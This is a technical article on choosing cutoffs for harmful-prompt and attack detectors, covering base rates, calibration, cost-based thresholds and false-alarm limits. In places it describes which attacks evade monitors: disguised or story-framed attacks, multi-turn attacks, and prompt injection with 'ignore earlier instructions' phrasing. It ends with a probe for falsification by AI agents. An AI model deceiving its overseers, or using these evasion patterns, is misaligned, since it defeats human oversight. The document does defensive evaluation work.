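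Suppose the benign prompts in the detector's test set were all everyday ones. In live traffic, 1 percent of prompts are harmful, and 5 percent of the benign ones come from nurses, novelists and security engineers, whose questions about poisons and malware score like harmful prompts, with a mean of +1. At a score of 2.30, the corrected probability is 0.50, but the true one is 0.14. Among prompts that score far above 2.30, nearly all the benign ones belong to this 5 percent, and they outnumber the harmful ones by about five to one, so no score means more than a 17 percent chance of harm.

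Harmful inputs can change as well. If half of the attacks in live traffic are disguised so that they score like ordinary prompts, with a mean of −1, recall at a cutoff of 0 falls from 84 to 50 percent. A new intercept can't separate the disguised attacks from ordinary prompts, because it moves every score equally.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a remedy for some of these cases. It treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and uses unlabelled data to adjust for changes in their proportions. This could help with the nurses and novelists if the training data included some prompts like theirs. The method assumes that only these proportions change, so it doesn't cover an entirely new kind of attack.

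### Estimating an unknown base rate

An operator often doesn't know the base rate, and labelling a random sample is an inefficient way to find out. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will contain none 37 percent of the time.

One alternative works backwards from the number of alarms. The share of inputs that a detector flags, F, equals πr + (1 − π)f, so

π = (F − f)/(r − f)

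At a base rate of 1 percent, the detector flags 16.5 percent of all inputs. With the correct false-positive rate of 15.9 percent, the formula recovers the 1 percent base rate. If the operator uses 14.9 percent instead, the estimate rises to 2.4 percent. Nearly all the alarms are false, so a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate by more than the actual share of harmful inputs.

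Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that estimates the base rate of new inputs from the classifier's probabilities instead of its verdicts. It takes the base rate of the training data as its first estimate and adjusts the probability for each new input to match. The average of the adjusted probabilities becomes the next estimate, and the method repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data, with a neural network trained on 500 examples of each class. When the true share of one class was 10 percent, their method estimated 14.7 percent on average and the older method 18.1 percent. Correcting the outputs with their estimate raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 percent, and correcting them with the true share raised it to 94.0 percent.

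They also describe a statistical test of whether the base rate has changed. In ten runs at each share, the test detected every change from 50 percent and raised no false alarms when the share was still 50 percent. But the lowest share in this experiment was 10 percent. An overestimate of 4.7 points would be nearly five times a true base rate of 1 percent, so the experiment only weakly supports using the method for very rare harms.

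### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate of records with traces of an intrusion is then 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000.

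| Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

If the program judges records in groups of ten, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms and at most two true alarms a day. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than recall, limits how useful such a program can be.

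This conclusion holds when recall is reasonably high, but lowering the false-positive rate can greatly reduce recall. The running detector needs a cutoff of 3.26 to reach a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and at that cutoff it catches only 1.2 percent of harmful inputs. At Axelsson's base rate, its precision would still be about 2 percent.

Axelsson also showed that when intrusions are this rare, the absence of an alarm is a very reliable sign that a record is harmless. This is a poor reason to trust a detector, because a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998 percent of the records correctly and miss every intrusion.

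Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore alarms if precision was low, even when there were few enough alarms to investigate them all. No one had tested this for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines 115 million network alerts that one American supercomputing centre collected over four years. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although an automatic system handled some of them from 2020 onwards. Only 0.01 percent of the alerts were associated with successful attacks, and the network monitoring could not detect four of the eleven successful attacks in that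 period.

At least 27 percent of the alerts came from attacks that failed, and 49 percent were benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched what it was supposed to match but the activity had a legitimate explanation. If failed attacks count as harmful, precision rises from 0.01 percent to at least 27 percent without any change to the detector. An operator therefore has to decide what counts as harmful before estimating a base rate. Yang and colleagues stress that the data come from one unusually open research network, so the percentages may be very different elsewhere.

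Security analysts describe their alarms similarly. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners, who confirmed that their tools raise many false alarms, and then studied the views of 21 in more depth. The practitioners attributed most of the false alarms to benign triggers. A novelist's question about poison would be a benign trigger for a prompt filter, because the filter correctly recognises the subject and only the context makes the request innocent.

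Analysts also respond to false alarms by narrowing the rules that cause them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1 percent of the exclusions based on a file path by choosing a suitable file name. So a high false-alarm rate can eventually reduce recall as well, even if staff investigate every alarm they receive.

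Better rules can avoid some of this burden. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules caused significantly more work for analysts if they matched a general sign of malicious behaviour or did not distinguish successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. One security team applied the paper's design principles and reduced its workload without losing coverage. Axelsson's arithmetic still limits precision at any given false-positive rate, but that rate partly depends on how people write the rules.

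### Why the ROC curve hides the effect

A ROC curve is the same at every base rate because neither recall nor the false-positive rate depends on the mix of harmful and benign inputs.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every cutoff. When the base rate falls, precision falls at each cutoff but recall stays the same, so each point on the curve moves straight down. A detector that guesses at random has expected precision equal to the base rate.

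Average precision summarises this curve in one number. To calculate it, a researcher lowers the cutoff step by step, multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that cutoff, and adds up the products. Suppose again that two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. At a cutoff of 0.9, recall is 0.5 and precision is 1. At 0.4, recall is 1 and precision is 2/3. Average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83. If the test set contained ten copies of each benign prompt, precision at the 0.4 cutoff would fall to 2/12 and average precision to 0.58, but the AUROC would still be 0.83.

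Baygin and colleagues ran a larger simulation of this kind. Their two test sets share the same 100 positive cases, but the second has 19 times as many negative cases, with the same distribution of scores.

| Share of positive cases | AUROC | Average precision | Precision of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.934 | 0.918 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.934 | 0.463 | 0.05 |

The scores separate the classes equally well in both sets. The set with an average precision of 0.463 even shows the greater improvement over random guessing, at nine times the baseline compared with less than twice in the other set. But someone who investigates the alarms in that first set will find that far fewer of them are real cases.

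You can't predict from AUROC alone how far average precision will fall as harmful inputs become rarer. In another simulation, *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.866 whether 50 percent or 1 percent of cases are positive, but average precision falls from 0.884 to 0.354. The detector in the running example has a higher AUROC, 0.921, but its average precision falls further, from about 0.92 to 0.27. At low base rates, average precision depends mostly on how many harmful inputs score above nearly all the benign ones, which is only a small part of what AUROC measures.

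Average precision is therefore comparable only between test sets with the same base rate. The same is true of the area under the precision-recall curve that OpenAI publishes for each category of its moderation model. A category can have a low figure because its scores are poor or because positive examples are rare in its test data.

Researchers can use one test set to estimate precision at several base rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) applies the precision formula at each cutoff of one test set and reports average precision for base rates of 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent. This method uses every harmful example at every base rate, so its estimates are less noisy than they would be if harmful examples were discarded to make them rarer. It assumes, as the correction for probabilities does, that the distribution of scores within each class stays the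 same.

When harmful inputs are rare, estimating a detector's precision requires a precise estimate of its false-positive rate. With 1,000 benign test inputs, one false alarm gives an estimated rate of 0.1 percent. If one input in 1,000 is harmful and the detector catches them all, that false alarm reduces the estimated precision from 100 to about 50 percent.

### A classifier fitted without safe text

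The Baszta classifier scores Polish text separately for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) fitted a temperature and a cutoff for each category on part of a benchmark with almost no safe text. Of its 520 prompts, 505 (97.1 percent) belonged to the crime category.

They chose the settings that gave the highest F1. On the whole benchmark, flagging everything as crime gives a recall of 100 percent, a precision of 97.1 percent and an F1 of 0.985 for that category, so letting safe inputs pass could raise F1 by at most 0.015. The chosen settings for crime were a temperature of 4.3 and a cutoff of 0.025. A typical safe input had a logit of −3.3. Dividing this by 4.3 gives −0.77, and the sigmoid of −0.77 is about 0.3, far above the cutoff. To pass, an input would have needed a logit below 4.3 × ln(0.025/0.975), or −15.8. With these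 settings, Baszta flagged every safe input as crime.

Baszta still scored well on the benchmark's test prompts, with a micro F1, which pools the decisions for all five categories, of 0.929. A classifier that flagged every prompt as crime and never used the other categories would have scored 0.910.

Shifting the logits for a lower base rate would not have been reliable, because that correction depends on how safe text scores, and 15 prompts outside the crime category, hardly any of them safe, are too few to estimate that. Górski and colleagues instead fitted new temperatures and cutoffs for the same model on data that covered all five categories and was about 39 percent safe texts. Macro F1 in this table is the plain average of the five categories' F1 scores.

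| Data used for fitting | Safe texts flagged | Macro F1, balanced data | Macro F1, original benchmark | Micro F1, original benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 100% | 0.742 | 0.700 | 0.932 |
| Balanced data | 5.5% | 0.952 | 0.496 | 0.778 |

Górski and colleagues describe the drop in performance as lost recall on adversarial prompts, although they measure it as F1. Recall and F1 are closely related here, because only 15 of the 520 prompts could cause a false alarm for crime. A micro F1 of 0.778 means the model still caught at least 64 percent of the harmful labels on the benchmark. The drop in macro F1 is less certain, because one of the five categories has only four positive examples.

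The false positive rate may also be higher than 5.5 percent on live traffic, because the balanced data came from the same sources as the training data, and 4.7 percent of its distinct texts also appeared in the training set. Even if the rate stayed at 5.5 percent and Baszta flagged every harmful input, its precision would be only 16 percent if 1 percent of inputs were harmful.

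## Choosing the cutoff from the costs of errors

Once an operator has correct probabilities for live traffic, the best cutoff depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful input than to stop a harmless one.

### Deriving the rule

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If an input has a probability p of being harmful, flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and letting it pass costs p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

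(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/21, or 4.8 percent. If a false alarm costs three times as much as a miss, the cutoff is 75 percent. The costs can be in money, hours or any other unit, because only their ratio affects the cutoff. On the logit scale, the cutoff is ln(C_FP/C_FN), or about −3.0 in the first example.

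Correct decisions can have costs too. Elkan gives the general rule, in which C_TN is the cost of passing a benign input and C_TP the cost of correctly flagging a harmful one:

p ≥ (C_FP − C_TN)/((C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP))

For example, if a person spends one unit of time on every alarm, right or wrong, C_FP and C_TP are both 1. With a miss still at 20, the cutoff rises from 4.8 to 5.0 percent.

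Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. He uses the example of a German credit dataset, which scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* still uses. In the dataset's cost table, lending to someone who defaults costs 5, refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, and both correct decisions cost 0. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. A bank that makes each of the four decisions once ends up 8 units worse off than one that makes four good loans, but adding up the costs in the table gives a difference of 6.

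The inconsistency doesn't affect the cutoff. Under either accounting, refusing a good applicant is 1 unit worse than lending, and refusing a bad one is 5 units better, so the bank should refuse anyone with at least a one-in-six chance of default. But the inconsistency does make the total costs wrong, which matters when comparing costs between populations with different shares of bad applicants.

### When 50 percent is the right cutoff

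When a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm, C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN) is one half. A 50 percent cutoff is then optimal, and gives the fewest errors in total, if the probabilities are calibrated for the population on which the detector runs.

Developers have other reasons to keep the default cutoff. It is simple, it lets them compare detectors without choosing a cutoff for each one, and it prevents them from choosing a cutoff that happens to do well on the test data. This last benefit matters most with small test sets, but a cutoff calculated from the costs of errors has it too, because the calculation doesn't use test data. Comparing detectors at the same cutoff is fair only if their scores have the same meaning, and many guard models' scores do not.

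An engineer can also make 0.5 the right cutoff by building the costs into training. Elkan proves that, for a learning method that uses a cutoff of 0.5, the number of benign training examples should be multiplied by C_FP/C_FN. If a false negative costs 20 times as much as a false positive, the engineer would keep one benign example in 20, chosen at random, so that a true probability of 4.8 percent comes out as 50 percent. But Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, partly because rebalancing has little useful effect on some standard learning methods. Applying the costs afterwards also avoids having to retrain the detector when they change.

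Suppose that 1 percent of inputs to the detector in the running example are harmful, which lowers the correct logit for every input by 4.6, and that a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The table shows how much the default cutoff can cost in this case. It gives expected results for a million inputs, with costs in units of one false alarm.

| Cutoff | Raw score | Recall | Precision | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
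|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sigmoid of 0.5 | 0 | 84% | 5% | 157,069 | 1,587 | 189,000 |
| Calibrated 50% | 2.30 | 9.7% | 67% | 483 | 9,028 | 181,000 |
| Calibrated 4.8% | 0.80 | 58% | 14% | 35,595 | 4,206 | 120,000 |
| No detector | – | 0% | – | 0 | 10,000 | 200,000 |

Both 50 percent cutoffs are only slightly better than having no detector. The raw one produces too many false alarms, and the calibrated one misses nine in ten harmful inputs. The calibrated 50 percent cutoff gives the fewest errors, about 9,500, but having no detector gives only 10,000. The best cutoff gives about 39,800 errors, but their total cost is a third lower than at the calibrated 50 percent cutoff, because most of them are false alarms, which cost less than missed harmful inputs.

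A precision of 14 percent can be acceptable here, even though six out of seven alarms are false. Each correct alarm avoids a loss of 20, while the roughly six false alarms that come with it each add a loss of 1.

Calibration matters here because the best cutoff is below 50 percent on the calibrated scale but 0.69 on the raw sigmoid scale. An engineer who correctly judged misses to be expensive but applied the 4.8 percent cutoff to the raw sigmoid scores would flag 98 percent of benign inputs. The total cost would be about 967,000, nearly five times the cost of using no detector.

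### What choosing by F1 implies about costs

Many researchers avoid specifying the costs of errors by choosing the cutoff that gives the highest F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if the probabilities are calibrated, this cutoff is half the best F1 the detector can reach.

The reason is visible in the formula. With TP, FP and FN as the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

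F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged inputs, divided by the sum of the number of flagged inputs and the number of harmful inputs. Flagging one more input with probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the operator should stop when p falls to F1/2.

For a calibrated detector, the cutoff that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so it can't exceed 0.5 and reaches 0.5 only if the detector is perfect. On a test set with equal classes, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67, so the best cutoff for a calibrated detector lies between 0.33 and 0.5. Tasawong and colleagues found that two guard models had their best F1 at a cutoff of about 0.1 on mostly balanced data, which suggests that those models' scores were too low as probabilities.

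Choosing by F1 still puts a price on misses, though an indirect one. A cutoff of F1/2 is the cheapest cutoff if a miss costs 2/F1 − 1 times as much as a false alarm. For the running detector, this gives:

| Base rate | Best F1 | Cutoff | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 42% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 16% | 5.2 |

The harm done by a missed attack is the same in both rows. Its implied cost almost quadruples only because attacks became rarer and the best F1 fell. A worse detector would also have a lower best F1, and so a higher implied cost. In the example where a miss costs 20, the F1 cutoff gives a total cost of about 143,000 per million inputs. This is lower than the total for either 50 percent cutoff, but only because the F1 cutoff's ratio of 5.2 happens to be closer to 20 than the default's ratio of 1.

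Lipton and colleagues describe two stranger consequences. A detector that cannot tell inputs apart maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything, however rare harm is. And whether a particular input should be flagged depends on the other inputs, which is not true under the cost rule. A prompt with a 10 percent chance of being harmful should be flagged if it is the most suspicious in its batch. But in a large batch where every other prompt has a 50 percent chance, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the cutoff is about 33 percent, so the same prompt should not be flagged.

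Even so, tuning the cutoff can greatly improve F1. On an artificial dataset with classes of very unequal size, *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports that a support vector machine trained with unequal error costs reached an F1 of 58.0 percent at its default cutoff and 67.5 percent, the best possible, after tuning. Logistic regression reached only 56.5 percent because the true probabilities did not follow the straight-line pattern it can fit, and moving the cutoff can't correct a poor ranking.

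Finding a good cutoff doesn't require calibrated scores. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks inputs in the same order as their true probabilities reaches the best F1 at some cutoff. Such a score also reaches the lowest total cost at some cutoff. An engineer can try every cutoff on labelled data, multiply the numbers of false alarms and misses by their costs, and keep the cutoff with the lowest total. Elkan suggests choosing the cutoff this way for naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose probabilities are usually too extreme but whose ranking tends to be good. The labelled data must have the same share of harmful inputs as live traffic, or the engineer must reweight them to match.

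### Costs that are unknown, disputed or paid by someone else

Few operators can say what a missed attack costs. They can at least see what different answers would mean. At a base rate of 1 percent, the running detector's best cutoffs are these:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Calibrated cutoff | Recall | False alarms per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.7% | 480 |
| 5 | 17% | 31% | 6,300 |
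| 20 | 4.8% | 58% | 35,600 |
| 99 | 1% | 84% | 157,100 |

The last row is the raw 0.5 cutoff, so an operator who keeps that default acts as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Any cutoff on a calibrated scale implies a ratio like this. If Reflex-Guard's probabilities are right, its default of 0.25 would make sense for an operator who considers letting a harmful prompt through three times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

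A rough estimate of the cost of a miss is often good enough. If the true cost is 20 and the operator assumes 10, the total cost is 6 percent higher than it needs to be. Assuming 40 makes it 9 percent higher, while applying a 50 percent cutoff to the calibrated probabilities makes it 51 percent higher. Disagreements by a factor of two therefore matter little for this detector, but assuming 99 instead of 5 raises the number of false alarms from 6,300 to 157,100.

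The cost of an error can also differ from one input to the next. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2 percent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is at least 40 percent, a $100 payment at 15 percent and a $1,000 payment at 3.8 percent. So it can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan (2001) points out in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* that a system may have to estimate both the probability and the cost for each new case. A prompt filter can do a simple version of this by using a separate cutoff for each category of harm. The cutoff should be much lower for requests for help with a nerve agent than for insults.

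These cutoffs also depend on the bank having to pay for fraud. If cardholders bore the loss instead, approving a $1,000 payment would earn the bank its 2 percent, or $20, whether or not the payment was fraudulent. That is as much as the bank could gain by refusing a fraudulent payment, so it would have no reason to refuse unless fraud was certain. The probabilities and the harm would be the same, but the cutoff would rise from 3.8 to 100 percent.

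Companies that run AI chatbots are in a similar position. The people harmed by a missed request are often strangers to the company, and the users it wrongly blocks lose time that never appears in its accounts. A company that counts only its own losses may put the cutoff too high or too low for everyone else. The formula can't settle whose losses should count, but anyone who uses it to set the cutoff has to state a ratio that others can dispute.

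### Two cutoffs with a band between them

An operator can also send doubtful inputs to a person or a more capable model instead of blocking or passing them. If a review costs C_R and always gives the right answer, it has a lower expected cost than passing the input when p is above C_R/C_FN, and a lower expected cost than blocking it when p is below 1 − C_R/C_FP.

If a false alarm costs 1, a miss 20 and a review 0.2, the operator should pass inputs with a probability below 1 percent, flag those above 80 percent and review the rest. At a base rate of 1 percent, the running detector would send 16.5 percent of inputs to review, and the total cost would fall from 120,000 to about 65,000. The two limits meet at 4.8 percent when a review costs about 0.95, so reviewing is not worthwhile if it costs more than that.

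Kramár and colleagues used both a single cutoff and a band for their Gemini probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the single cutoff by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. They gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the share of attacks missed a weight of 5. They gave a weight of 2 to the false-positive rate on benign security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain the 2017 Equifax breach.

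These weights count a percentage point on the false-positive rate ten times as heavily as a point on the miss rate. Because ordinary prompts far outnumber attacks, they still treat a single miss as worse than a single false alarm. If 1 percent of a million prompts are attacks, one point on the false-positive rate means 9,900 false alarms, while ten points on the miss rate mean 1,000 misses. The weights treat the two as equally bad, so a miss counts about 10 times as much as a false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a miss counts about 1,000 times as much.

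Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes missed so many. The table shows the error rates of the probe they selected for further experiments.

| Error on test data | Weight of 1 | Weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Benign short security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
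| Attacks over several turns missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

The new weight roughly halved the misses on short attacks and more than tripled both kinds of false alarm. The change in cutoff may not explain all of this, because Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each probe and kept the one with the best weighted score, so the two columns may come from different versions. With either weight, people who ask innocent questions about security are about ten times as likely as ordinary users to be flagged. This follows from the researchers' decision to accept occasional false alarms on such questions.

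The probe decides inputs with very low or very high scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, judges those in the band between. Kramár and colleagues let the two limits of the band move separately, although a symmetric band around the single cutoff would be simpler. Their method starts by sending every input to the language model. It then moves inputs to the probe in steps, with the probe passing the lowest-scoring inputs and flagging the highest-scoring ones. Each time, it chooses the step that adds the least error per language-model call saved.

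The combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or the language model alone. The probe deferred about 8 percent of inputs according to the main results, but about 3 percent according to an appendix. A combination could also beat the language model alone at about one-fiftieth of its running cost. The evidence is weaker for the gain in accuracy than for the saving, because the error bars are wide and the researchers compared different limits on the test data.

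Gemini 2.5 Flash also makes many errors, unlike the perfect reviewer in the calculation above. It missed 8.6 percent of the short attacks, the same share as the probe, and flagged 14 percent of the benign short security questions, twice the probe's share. Sending it more cases therefore increased the error beyond a certain point. Sending a band of scores to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer is more reliable than the detector on those cases.

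An operator with a fixed budget for reviews could use exactly that budget by switching at random between two pairs of limits. Kramár and colleagues advise against this for blocking misuse, because an attacker could resend the same request until it passed. An operator who chooses the pair of limits with the lowest error never needs to switch at random.

### One detector for two users

Two users of the same malware detector can have very different cutoffs. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on about 92,000 releases, 216 of them malicious, uploaded over 37 days to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. They set the cutoff to give a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent for PyPI's maintainers and 10 percent for a large software company.

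| False-positive rate | False alarms | Malicious releases found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 35 | 77 | 36% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 92 | 43% | 53% |
| 1% | 781 | 180 | 83% | 19% |
| 10% | 9,152 | 196 | 91% | 2% |
| 30% | 27,478 | 208 | 96% | 0.8% |

Moving from 0.1 to 1 percent finds 88 more malicious releases and adds 700 false alarms, about 8 for each extra release found. Moving from 1 to 10 percent adds about 520 false alarms for each extra release found. So among these five settings, 0.1 percent has the lowest total cost if a miss costs between 3 and 8 times as much as a false alarm, and 10 percent has the lowest if a miss costs between about 520 and 1,530 times as much.

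A malicious package on PyPI surely does more damage than eight wasted reviews of a minute each. The maintainers' setting still makes sense because they have only about 20 minutes a week for this work, and PyPI had already abandoned an earlier scanner that raised too many false alarms. A miss mostly harms the people who install the packages. The setting is closer to a limit on false alarms than to a balance between the harm from misses and the time lost to false alarms.

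Even this setting may take more time than the maintainers have. Montaruli and colleagues estimate about 15 minutes a week for reviewing false alarms, but the maintainers would also have to review the correct alarms, since they can't tell the two apart in advance. At a minute each, reviewing every alarm would take about 33 minutes a week.

The company had to watch only the 1,596 releases of packages it used. The cutoff that gave a 10 percent false-positive rate on PyPI produced 46 false alarms on these releases, a rate of 2.9 percent, perhaps because established packages look less suspicious than the average upload. No attack on these packages occurred during the 37 days, so recall on them is unknown.

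If recall was the same as on PyPI, the company's choice is easy to defend. A cutoff for a 1 percent rate would have given it 2 false alarms instead of 46, but would have caught 83 percent of attacks instead of 91 percent. If someone attacks one of its packages once every ten years and each false alarm takes a minute to review, the company's looser cutoff requires about 1,000 hours of extra review for every additional attack it catches. That time probably costs much less than a large company would lose if malicious code got into its products.

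## Setting the threshold by a limit on false alarms

PyPI's maintainers chose their cutoff based on how many false alarms they had time to review. An operator often knows this limit better than how much harm a miss would do. Suppose a filter screens 100,000 prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless, and the staff can review 1,000 alarms a day. The false-positive rate then can't be much above 1 percent. The operator can choose a cutoff that meets this limit, then measure how many harmful prompts the filter still catches.

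### The Neyman-Pearson threshold

This approach takes its name from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out in 1933 how to get the highest recall for a given false-positive rate. An operator applies it in three steps:

1. Decide on the highest tolerable false-positive rate, α.
2. Score a sample of benign inputs and set the threshold so that no more than a share α of them triggers an alarm.
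3. Score a sample of harmful inputs and report the recall.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, define the threshold as

τ = inf{t : P₀(s ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α}

Here s is the score, P₀ is the probability among safe inputs, and "inf" means the lowest value that meets the condition. With a limit of 1 percent, τ is the lowest score that at most 1 percent of safe inputs exceed.

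In the running example, the detector's benign scores have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. One percent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so a 1 percent limit on false alarms puts the threshold at −1 + 2.33 = 1.33. This is 0.33 standard deviations above the mean of the harmful scores, so the detector catches 37 percent of harmful inputs. The last two columns of this table assume that 1 percent of inputs are harmful.

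| Limit on false positives | Threshold | Recall | Precision | Probability of harm at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 76% | 7% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 0.64 | 64% | 11% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 1.33 | 37% | 27% | 12.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.09 | 14% | 58% | 40% |

The method depends only on the order of the scores, so they don't need to be calibrated probabilities. The operator also doesn't need to know the base rate or how much harm a miss would do. Only the third step uses harmful examples, so an operator who has none can still set a threshold, but won't know its recall.

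A limit on false alarms still implies how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. With a 1 percent limit and a 1 percent base rate, the probability of harm at the threshold is 12.5 percent, which would be the best cutoff if a miss were 7 times as bad as a false alarm. If the base rate fell to 0.1 percent, the threshold would stay at a score of 1.33, but the probability of harm at that score would be 1.4 percent, which implies that a miss is about 70 times as bad.

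Neyman and Pearson proved that, for a given false-positive rate, flagging the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio catches the most harmful ones. This ratio is the height of the harmful curve divided by the height of the benign curve at the input's score. For the detector in the running example it is exp(2s), which rises with the score s, so a single threshold on s is the best rule. No other rule based on this score can catch more than 37 percent of harmful inputs at a 1 percent false-positive rate. If the harmful scores had a larger standard deviation than the benign ones, very low scores would also be suspicious, and a single threshold would no longer be best.

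Tied scores can force an operator to accept a false alarm rate below the limit. Amazon Bedrock's severity scores, for example, take only six values. If 8 percent of benign inputs score at least 0.6 and 3 percent score at least 0.8, an operator with a 5 percent limit has to set the threshold at 0.8, which gives a false alarm rate of 3 percent.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Detectors with the same AUROC can have very different recall under a strict limit on false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a language model reads. One was a simple classifier based on the frequency of words and two-word phrases. On a difficult test set with 339 attacks and 339 harmless prompts that sound like attacks, its AUROC was almost the same as the running detector's.

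| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% | Recall at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running detector | 0.921 | 37% | 64% | 76% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.923 | 23% | 54% | 75% |
| The same classifier with added phrase flags | 0.778 | 1% | 5% | 14% |

The word-frequency classifier nearly matches the running detector at a 10 percent false-positive rate but falls well behind at 1 percent. The version in the last row also checks for typical attack phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The harmless prompts in this test contain similar wording, so the extra checks presumably gave many of them very high scores. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, this version catches only 4.7 percent of attacks, which is no better than flagging inputs at random, even though its AUROC of 0.778 makes it look moderately useful.

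Akinrele and Gowda also tested the prompt-injection scanner from LLM Guard, a ready-made toolkit for protecting AI applications. On the difficult set, it caught no attacks at a 1 percent false-positive rate and 0.3 percent of them at 5 percent. But on a larger set of conventional attacks, it had the highest recall of the detectors they compared at both rates. Readers can therefore learn little about a detector from a single published recall figure unless they know which benign inputs set the limit.

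These figures are probably optimistic, because Akinrele and Gowda read each recall off the ROC curve of the test data, whereas an operator would have to choose the threshold before seeing those prompts. Some of the figures are also imprecise. The test set that resembled the training data had only 40 benign prompts, so a 1 percent limit allowed no false alarms. On the difficult set, DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, had an average recall of 60 percent at a 5 percent false-positive rate, but the standard deviation across three training samples was 37 percentage points.

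Chen and colleagues found similar differences among detectors that learn only from safe text and flag whatever looks unusual. One method, applied to the hidden states of the language models Ministral 8B and Qwen3 8B, had AUROCs of 0.914 and 0.915, but its recall at a 5 percent false-positive rate was 67.5 percent for Ministral and 42.9 percent for Qwen3. Another method had an AUROC of only 0.829 on Ministral, yet its recall at that rate was 69.4 percent.

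Recall under a 5 percent limit on false alarms depends only on how many harmful inputs score higher than 95 percent of the benign ones. If a detector gives most harmful inputs very high scores but ranks the rest near the bottom, those low rankings reduce its AUROC, but its recall under the limit can still be high.

A classifier with an excellent AUROC can still have low recall when few false positives are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification, one of several kinds of deceptive behaviour by AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools). The agents were Gemini models, and the probe used the hidden states of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed records of their work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2 percent false-positive rate on neutral turns, it detected 56.8 percent of the trajectories (records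 of whole tasks) that contained falsification. At a 1 percent rate, it detected 18.9 percent.

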